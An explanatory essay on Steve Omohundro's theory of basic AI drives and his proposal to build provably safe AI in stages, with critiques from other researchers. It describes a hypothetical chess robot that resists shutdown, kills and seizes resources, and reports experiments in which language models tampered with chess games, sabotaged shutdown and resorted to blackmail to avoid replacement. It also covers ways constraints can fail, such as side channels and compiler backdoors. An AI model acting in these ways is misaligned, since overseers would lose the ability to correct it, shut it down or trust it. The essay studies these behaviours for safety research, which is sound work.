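# Steve Omohundro on AI drives and safe AI in the 2010s

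## Who Omohundro is and what he published in the 2010s

Steve Omohundro is an American computer scientist best known for his work on how advanced artificial intelligence would behave. In 2008 he argued that almost any AI system good enough at pursuing a goal would also try to protect itself and gather resources, whatever the goal was, unless its designers took steps to prevent it. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". During the 2010s he restated the argument in a book chapter and a journal article, and added a proposal for building AI in stages, with a mathematical proof of safety at each stage. Both reached a wider public through his talks, his short essays for the website Edge.org and, for a few weeks in 2014, news stories about dangerous chess robots.

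### Career

Omohundro earned degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, and in 1986 he published a 560-page book, *Geometric Perturbation Theory in Physics*. He was already moving into computing by then, and he recounts on the web page *Scientific Contributions* that he and Cliff Lasser designed the programming language StarLisp at the company Thinking Machines. StarLisp was for the Connection Machine, an early computer with a very large number of processors running in parallel. As a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, he co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research and started a group on machine vision and learning. He was one of the seven original developers of the mathematics program Mathematica and wrote its three-dimensional graphics. In the 1990s he led the team that developed the programming language Sather, and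 worked on systems that read lips, learned grammars from examples and searched collections of images.

As a student in 1977, Omohundro studied with John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language Lisp, and did several projects that involved proving properties of programs. He recalled this work in a July 2015 post on the Self-Aware Systems website, where he argued that developers should also prove safety properties of AI systems.

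Self-Aware Systems changed over the decade. In an article for the Australian magazine *Issues*, which he posted in January 2012, Omohundro presented it as a company developing software that would act on the meaning of information, whereas existing programs only manipulated bits. For his talks the year before, he had used the title of president of "Omai Systems", which he said was building safe intelligent systems. Later biographies, including the one at Edge, call Self-Aware Systems a think tank. The engineering seems to have passed to a second company, Possibility Research, which, according to CogWorld, aimed to find new foundations for AI in "precise mathematical semantics". In March 2014 Omohundro named five computer languages that Possibility Research was working on. One was for writing programs that are easy to analyse formally, and another was for stating the properties such programs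 must have. The other three dealt with models of the world, values and governance.

He later became chief scientist of the start-up AIBrain and a research scientist at Meta. His home page, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, lists his current position as founder and chief executive of Beneficial AI Research.

### Basic terms and the 2008 paper

Much of Omohundro's vocabulary comes from economics. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. For example, a traveller with a train to catch might rate catching it by bus 10, catching it by taxi 7 because of the fare, and missing it 0. If the bus arrives in time on 60% of days and the taxi on 95%, the expected utility of the bus is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and that of the taxi is 0.95 × 7 = 6.65. A *rational system* picks the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs, so a rational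 traveller takes the taxi. If the traveller learns that the bus is in time on 80% of days, the expected utility of the bus rises to 8, and the traveller takes the bus instead. A system can be rational in this sense whatever its goal, even if the goal is appalling.

An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. For example, a traveller needs a charged phone to call a taxi. A charged phone also helps with ordering dinner or finding a street, so people with very different plans will all want one. Omohundro's *drives* are instrumental goals that systems with very different aims share in this way. His usual example is a robot that cares only about winning at chess and therefore resists being unplugged.

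*Formal methods* are techniques for proving mathematically that a model of a program or machine has a stated property. An engineer can watch traffic lights for a month without seeing green in both directions at once and still not know that it can't happen. A proof would rule it out for every sequence of inputs, provided the model matches the real lights. Omohundro liked to cite Intel, which wrote off $475 million over a division error in its Pentium chip and then began using formal methods to verify its hardware.

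Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) went online in November 2007 and appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, the date usually given for it. It argues that a goal-seeking system has reason to study and improve its own workings, since a better algorithm benefits it for the rest of its existence. To make sure that improved versions still serve the same goal, the system will try to express that goal as a utility function, and it will act more and more like the rational agent of economics. It will protect the utility function from changes and its measure of success from corruption. It will also try to avoid damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro defined these drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a ten-minute talk at the conference in Memphis, he told AI researchers that the argument covered every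 system they had discussed there, whether it used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

### Talks and papers, 2011 to 2018

The 2008 argument has an obvious gap, because no real machine can compute the perfectly rational action in a complicated world. Omohundro addressed this in mid-2011, in talks at Monash University and at the Singularity Summit in Melbourne. He proposed the rationally shaped system (he said "rationally-shaped mind" at the time), which has limited computing power and is designed by a fully rational designer to do as well as those limits allow. According to the abstract of the Monash talk, on the Self-Aware Systems site, these limited systems show the same drives as fully rational ones "in many regimes", a more careful claim than the one from Memphis.

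The Monash abstract also contains the staged plan, but not its later name. Engineers would begin with deliberately limited systems, prove that these stay within set bounds, and use them to help design stronger ones. Omohundro called this "AI scaffolding" in the *Issues* article of January 2012, and the "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy in a draft of his chapter "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", which he posted that March. The chapter was for a Springer volume on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. It includes the chess robot, the theory of rational action and its computational limits, the drives, and the scaffolding, all of which he would use for the rest of the decade.

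In December 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored a conference on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Omohundro (2012) organised his talk, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, around three problems: how to build useful, partly autonomous systems with high confidence that they will do no harm; how to detect and defend against badly designed or malicious systems; and how to make sure that more advanced systems serve human values in the long run.

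The journal article, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013), grew out of the keynote. Omohundro posted a preprint on 26 February 2013, and the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* put the final version online on 10 April 2014. The article has the same core as the 2012 chapter but opens with military and commercial competition, which Omohundro expected to push people out of decisions that have to be fast, such as those in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He added sections on how vulnerable existing computer infrastructure is and on harmful systems and how to stop them. The article also gives reasons why somebody would build something like the chess robot, which a reader of the chapter could take for a philosopher's puzzle.

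He then presented this material in California. He gave an invited talk, "Positive Artificial Intelligence", at a Stanford symposium in March 2014, and spoke to about 300 people at the research centre Xerox PARC in September. In October, Jerry Kaplan's Stanford course on the philosophy and ethics of AI discussed the article, and Omohundro spoke to the class five days later. The slides, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2014), run from economic pressure, arms races and dangers to "Power of Mathematics" and "Path to Human Thriving".

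Omohundro's 2015 talks at IBM Research in March and at the research institute SRI in April had a new title, "AI, Robotics, and Smart Contracts". For the abstract he reused the PARC text almost word for word and added a passage on smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that a decentralised computer network runs automatically. By then he was stating the argument for drives in the same few sentences each time, and the new material was about tools for control.

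On 17 August 2016 he spoke on AI and human safety to a group named Million AI Startups, in a talk his site calls the "AIBrain Talk". In the summary he left out the chess robot and cited recent events: three crashes of Teslas on autopilot, a security robot that ran over a small child, the Dallas police's use of a robot to kill a suspect, and an automated investment fund that lost $56 million to a bug in a smart contract. None of these involved a machine protecting itself or seeking resources, so they support a more general call for care in building automated systems but add no evidence for or against his theory of drives.

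Alongside the talks, he wrote for Edge, which asks a number of thinkers one question a year and publishes their short answers. His first contribution was "2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics" (Omohundro, 2015), and his second, in 2016, was "Deep Learning, Semantics, and Society". He also answered the 2017 and 2018 questions.

### How the 2014 article reached the public

The publisher, Taylor & Francis, made the article free to read and issued a press release headlined *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* The release opens with a joke about a chess computer that turns out to be a sore loser, mentions *The Terminator*, and lists four kinds of harmful behaviour. Its last paragraph gives the remedy but describes it slightly inaccurately. According to the release, developers should first build a sequence of provably safe systems and then apply them "to all future autonomous systems". In the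 article, people use the early systems as tools to design later systems and prove those safe too. The science news site Phys.org ran the same text on 17 April as *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), and the new headline alone makes it read like a piece about prevention.

Most outlets emphasized the dangers. At the defence news site Defense One, Tucker (2014), in *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising*, tied the story to the film *Transcendence*, which was opening that week. Tucker included Omohundro's condition that antisocial AI was probable "unless we start designing AI systems very differently today", and added that there was still time to stop the uprising. Such conditions tend to get lost when a story is repeated. The extract in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) describes the chess robot turning on the roboticist, followed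 by the remark that a more logical robot is more likely to fight you to the death. Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, linked to 17 articles in English, French, Spanish, Dutch and Romanian, including one in the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen* whose link translates as "science is designing robots that will eventually murder us". He noted that most of the articles dwelt on the dangers, while some also discussed the approaches to safety.

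The menace in the coverage came from Omohundro himself, who wrote that the chess robot "will become a killer". Four of the seven sentences in his abstract are about pressures, harmful behaviour and weak infrastructure. The other three are about provably safe systems, stopping harmful ones, and scaffolding. So the article is split fairly evenly between the problem and the response, and much of the coverage reported the problem.

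Omohundro's article drew unusual attention for this journal. On 11 May 2014, a month after publication, he reported on the Self-Aware Systems site that readers had downloaded it more than 10,000 times, a record for the journal. In *Positive Intelligent Technologies*, a later introduction to his work from Self-Aware Systems, he says that it reached 10,000 in its first week, a claim he didn't make in his posts at the time. The publisher's contents page for the special issue, *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), edited by Vincent C. Müller, lists 17,559 views for the article by 9 June 2015, more than three times as many as the rest of the issue combined. Anders Sandberg's paper on the ethics of brain emulations came second, with 2,020. CrossRef had found two articles citing Omohundro's, the same number as for András Kornai's paper in the same issue, which had 62 views. By then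 the article had drawn much more public than scholarly attention, though fourteen months is a short time for citations to build up.

Omohundro attributed the surge of interest partly to recent warnings about AI by Stephen Hawking and others, and in May 2014 he discussed the subject on radio shows in Boston and Los Angeles. The writer James Barrat had already written about the drives for general readers in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book Omohundro describes as "based in part on our work". Barrat wrote about them again in the *Huffington Post* in April 2015. In the passage that Omohundro reposted, Barrat wrote that the drives put superintelligent machines on a collision course with people unless designers take great care, but he didn't mention scaffolding.

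On 26 February 2015 the Ontario television station TVO put Omohundro and Barrat on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso. The programme, "Rise of the Machines?", discussed whether Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were right to fear AI. In June 2019 the podcast How Researchers Changed the World devoted a 33-minute episode, *The ethical implications of artificial intelligence*, to the article, and described it as being about how to design machines that are safe and benefit people.

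## Why he expected AI systems to protect themselves and seek resources

Omohundro's argument starts with competition, which pushes people to hand over decisions that must be made quickly to machines. Engineers want these machines to choose consistently, and a machine that does so acts as if it were maximising expected utility. More resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and a machine that is switched off can reach hardly any goal. So a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and it will do so unless something else in its goal outweighs that reason.

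### Fast decisions and consistent choices

Omohundro set out the early steps of his argument most fully in the 2014 article. Traders gain from being milliseconds faster than their rivals, and bidders in online auctions gain from acting at the last moment. The pressure to act quickly is even stronger in war. He cited a 2010 US Air Force prediction that humans would be the weakest link in many systems by 2030, and a 2011 Defense Department report in which full autonomy was the ultimate goal for ground weapons. He also posted excerpts from the preprint as short pieces, including *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013).

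His main example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Preventing all harm from incoming missiles isn't a good enough goal for its control software, because each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the rockets they shoot down often cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The software therefore has to weigh expected harm against expected cost. If interceptors never miss and human lives are left out of the calculation, spending $100,000 to stop a rocket with a 1% chance of doing $5 million of damage is a waste, because the expected damage is only $50,000. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $250,000 and the system should fire.

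Economists have shown that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes choose inconsistently, and others can exploit that. Suppose an agent would pay a dollar to exchange plan C for plan B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. After three trades it has plan C again and three dollars less. Omohundro concluded that designers of important systems will want to avoid such losses, so they will build expected utility maximisers, or something close.

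This step is open to question. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but doubts that the threat of sure losses will force them to. Omohundro acknowledged that an irrational habit can survive in nature as long as no competitor exploits it. And Iron Dome's control software can make perfectly consistent decisions about rockets without having any preference about its own survival, because its only options are to fire or not to fire. A system can have these drives only if it can foresee being switched off and has some way to prevent it.

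### The formula for rational action

In both papers Omohundro gave a formula for what a fully rational system does. Time runs in steps from 1 to N. At each step *t* the system receives a sensation, S_t (a camera image, for instance), and then takes an action, A_t. The rational action at step *t* is

$$A_t^R=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\sum_{S_{t+1:N}}U(S_{1:N})\,P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:t-1},\,a,\,A_{t+1:N}^R)$$

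The superscript R marks an action as rational, *a* is an action the system could take now, and a subscript such as 1:N covers every step from 1 to N. U is the utility function, which assigns a number to each complete sequence of sensations. P is the system's prior probability distribution, meaning its initial beliefs about which sensations would follow from which actions. For each action it could take now, the system goes through every possible sequence of future sensations, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results (the Σ). "Argmax" picks the action with the largest total. The later actions in the formula are also rational, so the system has to work out what it would do later before it can decide what to do now. The formula needs no extra term for learning, because the sensations already received change which futures are probable.

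But with S possible sensations and A possible actions at each of N time steps, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N·S^N·A^N computational steps. If N, S and A are all 10, that comes to 10 × 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^21. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years, and adding an eleventh time step would multiply the work by 110.

### Systems with limited computing power

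Rationally shaped systems were Omohundro's answer to this. The 2012 chapter, printed in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, gives the exact definition. A fully rational designer, the "shaper", chooses from a class C of machines with limited computing power. Each machine has an internal state x_t, a rule T for updating the state after each sensation, and a rule A that turns the state into an action. The shaper picks the pair of rules that does best:

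$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{(A,T)\in C}\sum_{S_{1:N}}U(S_{1:N})\,P(S_{1:N}\mid A(x_1),\ldots,A(x_N))$$

The machine may never calculate an expected utility, since the shaper has done the calculation in advance.

The shaper's best choice depends on how much computing power the machine has. With almost none, the best machine always does the same thing, which works if the reward is always on the left. With a little more, it responds directly to what it senses. At the next level, it can do simple learning, such as trying two levers with unknown payoffs for a while and then sticking to the better one. Machines with more computing power remember past episodes and build models of the world to reason with. More powerful machines still can reason about their own reasoning, followed by machines that can redesign themselves completely, and finally fully rational ones.

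Omohundro's two papers differ on how strongly the drives apply to limited systems. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that they apply "almost as strongly" as to fully rational ones, and gave the example of insects, which dodge predators by fixed reflexes. In the 2014 article he wrote that limited systems show all the problematic drives if they are "sufficiently powerful". Weaker ones may at first be unable to act on the drives fully, but he wrote that they will try to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. The later version is easier to defend but harder to test, because he gave no measure of sufficient power, and a system that shows no drives might always be too weak.

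Another problem with the definition is that the U in the second formula belongs to the shaper. A fully rational shaper who wants a chess robot that people can switch off will choose one, if the class C contains one. So limited computing power doesn't by itself produce dangerous drives in a shaped system. They appear when the shaper's own goal is as narrow as the robot's, or when an ordinary engineer writes down a simple goal and fails to foresee its consequences. Omohundro's worry was the second case, which he illustrated with the chess robot.

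### The drives of a chess robot

The robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because its utility function gives murder no negative weight. By the same reasoning, it would strengthen its body, store its data in several places, and guard against intruders and deception.

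Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose the robot expects 600 more wins if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. An attempt to block the switch works nine times in ten, and the effort costs the equivalent of 5 wins whether it works or not. Blocking then scores 0.9 × 600 − 5 = 535, against 0 for giving way. Even a 1% chance of success would be worth the effort, since 0.01 × 600 − 5 = 1. If the designer adds a penalty for attempting to block the switch, the robot gives way once the penalty is above 535. But a robot that expects 6,000 wins would need a penalty above 5,395, so a designer who sets the figure has to know how much the robot stands to gain. (Robots may also find ways round a penalty, a difficulty that Omohundro's plan for building AI in stages tries to deal with.)

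The result also depends on whose wins count. Suppose the owners want to replace the robot with a newer one that would win the same 600 games. If the utility function counts only the first robot's wins, the robot still blocks them. If it counts wins by any robot, giving way scores 600 and blocking scores 595, so the robot lets them switch it off. Omohundro accepted this in the 2012 chapter, writing that a system convinced that another was equally dedicated and better at using its resources "would willingly sacrifice itself". He expected such cases to be rare, because a system can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's.

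The chess robot has most reason to protect its utility function. If someone tries to make it play checkers as well, it will resist, because it would then play less chess, which scores badly under its current goal. Omohundro allowed for exceptions under duress. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep part of its goal than be destroyed.

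The robot has reason to copy itself, because losing one robot matters less when others are playing. Depending on how the goal is worded, copies may also win more games in total. More computing power improves the robot's play, and money buys chess books and tutors. Nothing in the goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks if that is the easiest way to get these resources. Getting them early is better, because the robot can use them for longer and keep rivals away from them. Omohundro extended this argument to space exploration, since most resources are in space.

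The robot would use what it already has more efficiently, for example through a faster search algorithm. It would also divide its computing time so that an extra hour is equally useful on every task. If another hour on openings would win three more games and another hour on endgames only one, it should move time to openings until the gains are equal. Self-improvement takes this furthest. As Omohundro had argued in 2008, the robot would redesign itself to serve its utility function and become more rational in the process. Overall, he wrote, the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

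In the chapter, he calls systems "perverse" if they aim to destroy themselves, change their own goals, use up their resources or be wrong about the world, and he sets them aside as irrelevant to practical technology. In January 2016, he summarized the case for self-protection in one sentence on the Self-Aware Systems site, writing that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, while some listeners at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object. The argument is hard to dispute for a robot whose only goal is to play good chess and which can affect whether it is switched off, and most of the disagreement is about how many real systems resemble that robot.

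### What the argument leaves open

The formula for rational action can't be used to predict behavior without some restriction on the utility function. If U is 7 for every sequence of sensations, every action has an expected utility of 7, and being switched off is as good as anything else. If U is highest when the system is off, the system will try to switch itself off. Tarsney excludes constant utility functions because a system with one effectively has no goals. That is reasonable, but it leaves all the non-constant functions, and Omohundro's claim that "most simple utility functions" lead to harm requires some way of counting them.

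The philosophers Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach objected to Omohundro's whole approach in a response printed directly after the 2012 chapter. They called the selfish utility maximiser an outdated model of evolution and economic behaviour, and pointed out that even bacteria cooperate. Simple rules of thumb may serve an organism better than laborious optimisation. If that is all Omohundro meant by "as rational as possible", they wrote, his thesis ends up "predicting nothing but allowing everything". They also accused him of assuming that machines will do something just because they can. That charge seems unfair, since he explained that the robot would resist because it wins more games that way. But their complaint about vagueness is a good one, and his qualifier "sufficiently powerful" didn't resolve it. Allen and Wallach agreed with him that machines need careful design.

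A few years later, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) presented a formal model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The model divides a universe into regions and gives an agent a utility function that adds up how good the final state of each region is. Actions can use up resources or produce them, and resources gained in one region allow further actions in others. The agent may not care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where humans live. They proved that every optimal strategy then involves taking resources from that region if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses up and allows a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

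In their toy example, an agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If a region it doesn't value has three bits and there are three 0s elsewhere, it burns all three bits and turns the three 0s into 1s. If it does value the region, it still sets the bits there to 1 or burns them, regardless of what anyone living there would prefer.

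Omohundro called the paper "a great start". It supports his claim about resources better than his claim about shutdown, because the agent exists outside the universe it acts on, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can represent its death only crudely. Their agent also finds the best strategy however long that takes, so the theorems don't show when a limited system would begin to behave this way. The theorems do count against the common objection that powerful systems would trade with people and have no need to rob them. In the model, the agent trades only while trade gains it more resources than force would.

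### The dispute over power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues addressed the counting problem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They took a fixed set of rewards, assigned it to the states in every possible way, and asked which actions are optimal most often. Suppose an agent must end up either shut down or in one of three rooms, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, so the agent avoids it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that an action leading to a larger set of possible futures tends to be optimal for more of the assignments. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range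 of other decision procedures.

Philosophers have questioned what this shows. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the best reward is in Dreamland three times out of four, so by the same counting most agents will go there and stay. Either designers can solve the problem by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much like being off, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

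Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a trained system by reassigning its rewards. We can imagine that someone who helps an old lady across the street had a robber's values instead, and we can list many more crimes than kindnesses, but it doesn't follow that the person nearly became a criminal. This objection is weaker against Omohundro than against Turner and colleagues, because Omohundro assumed that people would choose simple goals, not that goals would arise at random. But Thorstad observes that language models don't need the sort of formal goal Omohundro had in mind and can understand a badly worded request. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. That is a fair example of understanding, but an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do when it has tools and a task.

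The theorems also don't show that a system would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument from drives to catastrophe requires. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad doesn't rob banks to get it, and few people who like money want to rule the world. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, accepts that some instrumental goals are widely shared but doubts that power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce a system's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

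Tarsney defends part of Omohundro's position. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent that no longer exists has only one such distribution left, the one that results from its doing nothing. If it survives, it can usually produce that distribution by doing nothing, and can produce others by acting. An agent whose goals we don't know is therefore more likely than not to choose survival, and will often give something up or take a risk to survive. The case for resources is similar but looser, since it assumes that resources help with every goal. The survival argument is also idealised, because a robot that blocks its off switch and then does nothing leaves its owners in a different position from one that lets them switch it off.

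Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney therefore concludes that the shared goals are real but may be little help in predicting what an agent will do, unless it has a good chance of near-absolute power. This seems about right. Omohundro found a real reason for self-protection that very different systems share, but its strength depends on what else a system values and what it can do.

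### Experiments on language models

Several experiments published in 2025 found behaviour that looked like what Omohundro had predicted. In one, the research group Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer and told them to win at chess against a much stronger chess program. In results released that February, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11%. Older models such as GPT-4o tried it only after the researchers had nudged them. This supports the general worry that a system with a narrow goal may use means nobody intended. However, the models weren't protecting themselves or gathering resources, and they may have read "win" as permission to win by any means.

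Palisade's shutdown experiments were closer to Omohundro's example of a robot that resists being unplugged. The models worked through simple math problems until a message warned them that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models faced conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

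Their result is evidence against a fixed wish to survive, but less clearly against Omohundro's argument. A robot that resists being switched off because it would then fail to reach its goal should stop resisting when accepting shutdown becomes part of the goal, just as the chess robot does when the penalty passes 535. In Palisade's later paper, however, some models, including Grok 4, kept interfering despite explicit instructions not to, up to 97% of the time in some conditions. The rates changed with the wording and with whether the prompt evoked self-preservation. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is supposed to be given more weight. A system reasoning carefully from a stable goal would be less sensitive to such details.

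Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in an invented company. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have been role-playing, because the scenario read like a thriller. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This makes pure role-playing a less likely explanation, though a model's stated view of its situation may not drive its behaviour.

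All these rates are for models released in 2024 and 2025, and none of the experiments establishes why the models resist. A system may resist because it works out that being turned off would defeat its goal, as Omohundro argued. It may also have learned to resist in training, either from human writing, in which characters threatened with death usually fight back, or from being rewarded for finishing tasks regardless of obstacles. Omohundro's point about successors suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. If resistance comes from the goal, it should fade when the system believes that its replacement will pursue the same goal at least as well. Anthropic ran a similar test in which the company's aims didn't conflict with the model's but the model was still going to be replaced, and some models still resorted to blackmail. That looks more like a habit than a calculation, and a designer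 couldn't remove such a habit just by writing a better utility function.

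## His plan for building safe AI in proven stages

Omohundro thought that designers couldn't make the chess robot safe by penalising one bad behaviour after another. He instead proposed scaffolding, which restricts what early systems can do and relaxes the limits only as far as proofs allow.

### Why he didn't trust penalties

In the 2012 chapter, the chess robot can use money for its chess. It learns that people collect money from cash machines, so it has a reason to rob those people. The designer adds a penalty for going within ten feet of a cash machine, and the robot robs people from ten feet away. If the designer penalises stealing money, the robot can steal something else, or get people's money in a way that doesn't count as stealing. If the designer penalises taking things by force, the robot can hire someone to do it. Each penalty discourages one way of getting money, but money is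 still just as useful for chess, so the robot switches to another way.

Omohundro concluded that it is much easier to describe what we want a system to do than to foresee everything we don't want it to do. His example assumes that the robot takes its rules literally, and a language model today would probably understand what the designer meant. But a system can understand a rule without pursuing its purpose. The models that tampered with their chess games in Palisade's experiment may have understood what people usually mean by winning.

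He therefore preferred to restrict what an early system could do. It might run only on one particular computer, for a fixed time and on a fixed energy budget. A program that can't act outside its computer can't rob anyone, however it interprets "stealing". Omohundro accepted that such a system would be less powerful and less creative in responding to unexpected situations.

### How scaffolding works

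The name comes from construction. Ancient builders laid a stone arch over a wooden form and removed the wood once the arch could stand by itself. In Omohundro's plan, the limited early systems serve as the wooden form.

Engineers begin with a formal model of the computer the system will run on, including its hardware, machine language and operating system. They state the safety constraints precisely and prove that, in the model, the program satisfies them. In slides from 2011, Omohundro listed five constraints. The program must run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and improve itself only in specified ways. Any computation it starts must also meet these constraints, because otherwise the program could stay within its own energy budget but launch a second program without one. Omohundro expected such constraints to counter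 the drives largely by keeping the system from gaining resources.

A small invented program shows what such a proof involves. The program starts with 100 units of energy. Before each action, it compares the energy the action needs with the amount left. It blocks the action if there isn't enough, and otherwise subtracts the energy needed. The amount left starts above zero and no permitted action can make it negative, so it never becomes negative. This proof doesn't depend on how the program chooses its actions, so it holds however intelligent the program is. But it assumes that every action goes through the check and that the program measures the energy needed correctly.

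As a fallback, the system switches itself off if conditions move outside tightly set bounds. The 2012 chapter combines this with ordinary problem-solving. The system searches freely for good actions, but it can always use a built-in action that provably meets the constraints.

Engineers would then use this first system, which Omohundro calls S1 in his slides, to help design a less constrained S2 with stronger guarantees, and hardware that is easier to model. They would also use it to study human values and to plan a "global immune system" against dangerous AI. S2 would help design S3, and so on. S1 would have to be limited enough to prove safe, yet clever enough to help with moral questions that philosophers have argued about for thousands of years. Omohundro didn't show that one system could be both. This may be possible, since his constraints limit a system's resources and actions more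 than its intelligence.

In an interview titled *Designing AI Infrastructures that Sustain the Human Race* (Faggella, 2015), Omohundro asked for "a very high confidence of safety" at every stage. Confidence has to be very high because small risks add up. Suppose there are ten stages, each with an independent 1% chance of an undetected flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. To keep the total below 1%, engineers would have to reduce the risk at each stage to about 0.1%. Flaws may not be independent, however. If all ten proofs rely on the same model of a chip, the total risk may be lower, but one mistake in that model could undermine every stage.

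The plan also needs time, and Omohundro told Faggella that he wanted people to develop these technologies "very carefully and very slowly". But his own argument starts from the premise that companies and armies gain from being fast. A developer who skips the proofs will probably finish first, so scaffolding depends on some way of restraining developers who don't use it.

### Why he wanted both a proof and a willing system

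In principle, engineers can constrain any system, whatever its goals. But a system with an incentive to break the constraints will look for places where the formal model is wrong. Omohundro gave an example from cryptography. Researchers showed that one virtual machine could steal a decryption key from another on the same computer. The two were supposed to be separate, but they shared the processor's instruction cache, whose behaviour revealed information about the key.

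He therefore wanted to choose a utility function that would make the system "want" to obey its constraints. The function might, for example, place a high value on shutting down gracefully and a low value on resources outside a fixed pool. The designers still need a proof, because the system may fail to find the actions that keep it within its constraints, or may understand the constraints differently than they do. An outside proof uses the designers' own model, so the constraints keep the meaning the designers intended.

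The engineers must also be able to trust their tools. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system UNIX, described how to hide a security hole in a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into instructions for the machine. His altered compiler inserted a secret way in whenever it compiled UNIX. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it made the same alterations to the new compiler. Engineers could therefore prove the source code of both programs correct and still have the security hole on their machines.

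Omohundro proposed starting with a proof checker, a program that only tests whether each step of a proof follows the rules. Checkers are short enough for people to inspect by hand and rewrite for a different machine. A checker for the proof language Metamath, for example, takes 300 lines of Python. Engineers can then use the checker to verify proofs about larger programs, including compilers and operating systems. If the checker is sound, they can trust any proof it accepts, even one produced by a hostile machine.

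### Stopping harmful systems

Omohundro expected that once designs for powerful systems were widely available, anyone could turn one into a harmful system with a simple change to its utility function. He listed seven kinds, roughly from bad to worse:

| Kind | What makes it harmful |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its designers meant it to be safe but made mistakes |
| Simplistic | Its goal has harmful effects that nobody intended |
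| Greedy | It gains utility by controlling as much matter and energy as possible |
| Destructive | It gains utility by using up energy as fast as possible |
| Murderous | It gains utility by destroying other systems |
| Sadistic | It gains utility by thwarting other systems' goals |
| Sadoprolific | It creates as many other systems as possible and thwarts their goals |

The chess robot is simplistic. Omohundro did not estimate how likely each kind was, but the first two are probably the most likely because carelessness is enough to produce them.

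A harmful system has an advantage over a safe one because it has no safety limits. It can act more aggressively and use its resources more efficiently, so safe systems need more resources to keep up. Omohundro compared harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out early but extremely hard to contain later. It is best to prevent harmful systems from being built, and next best to stop them before they gain many resources.

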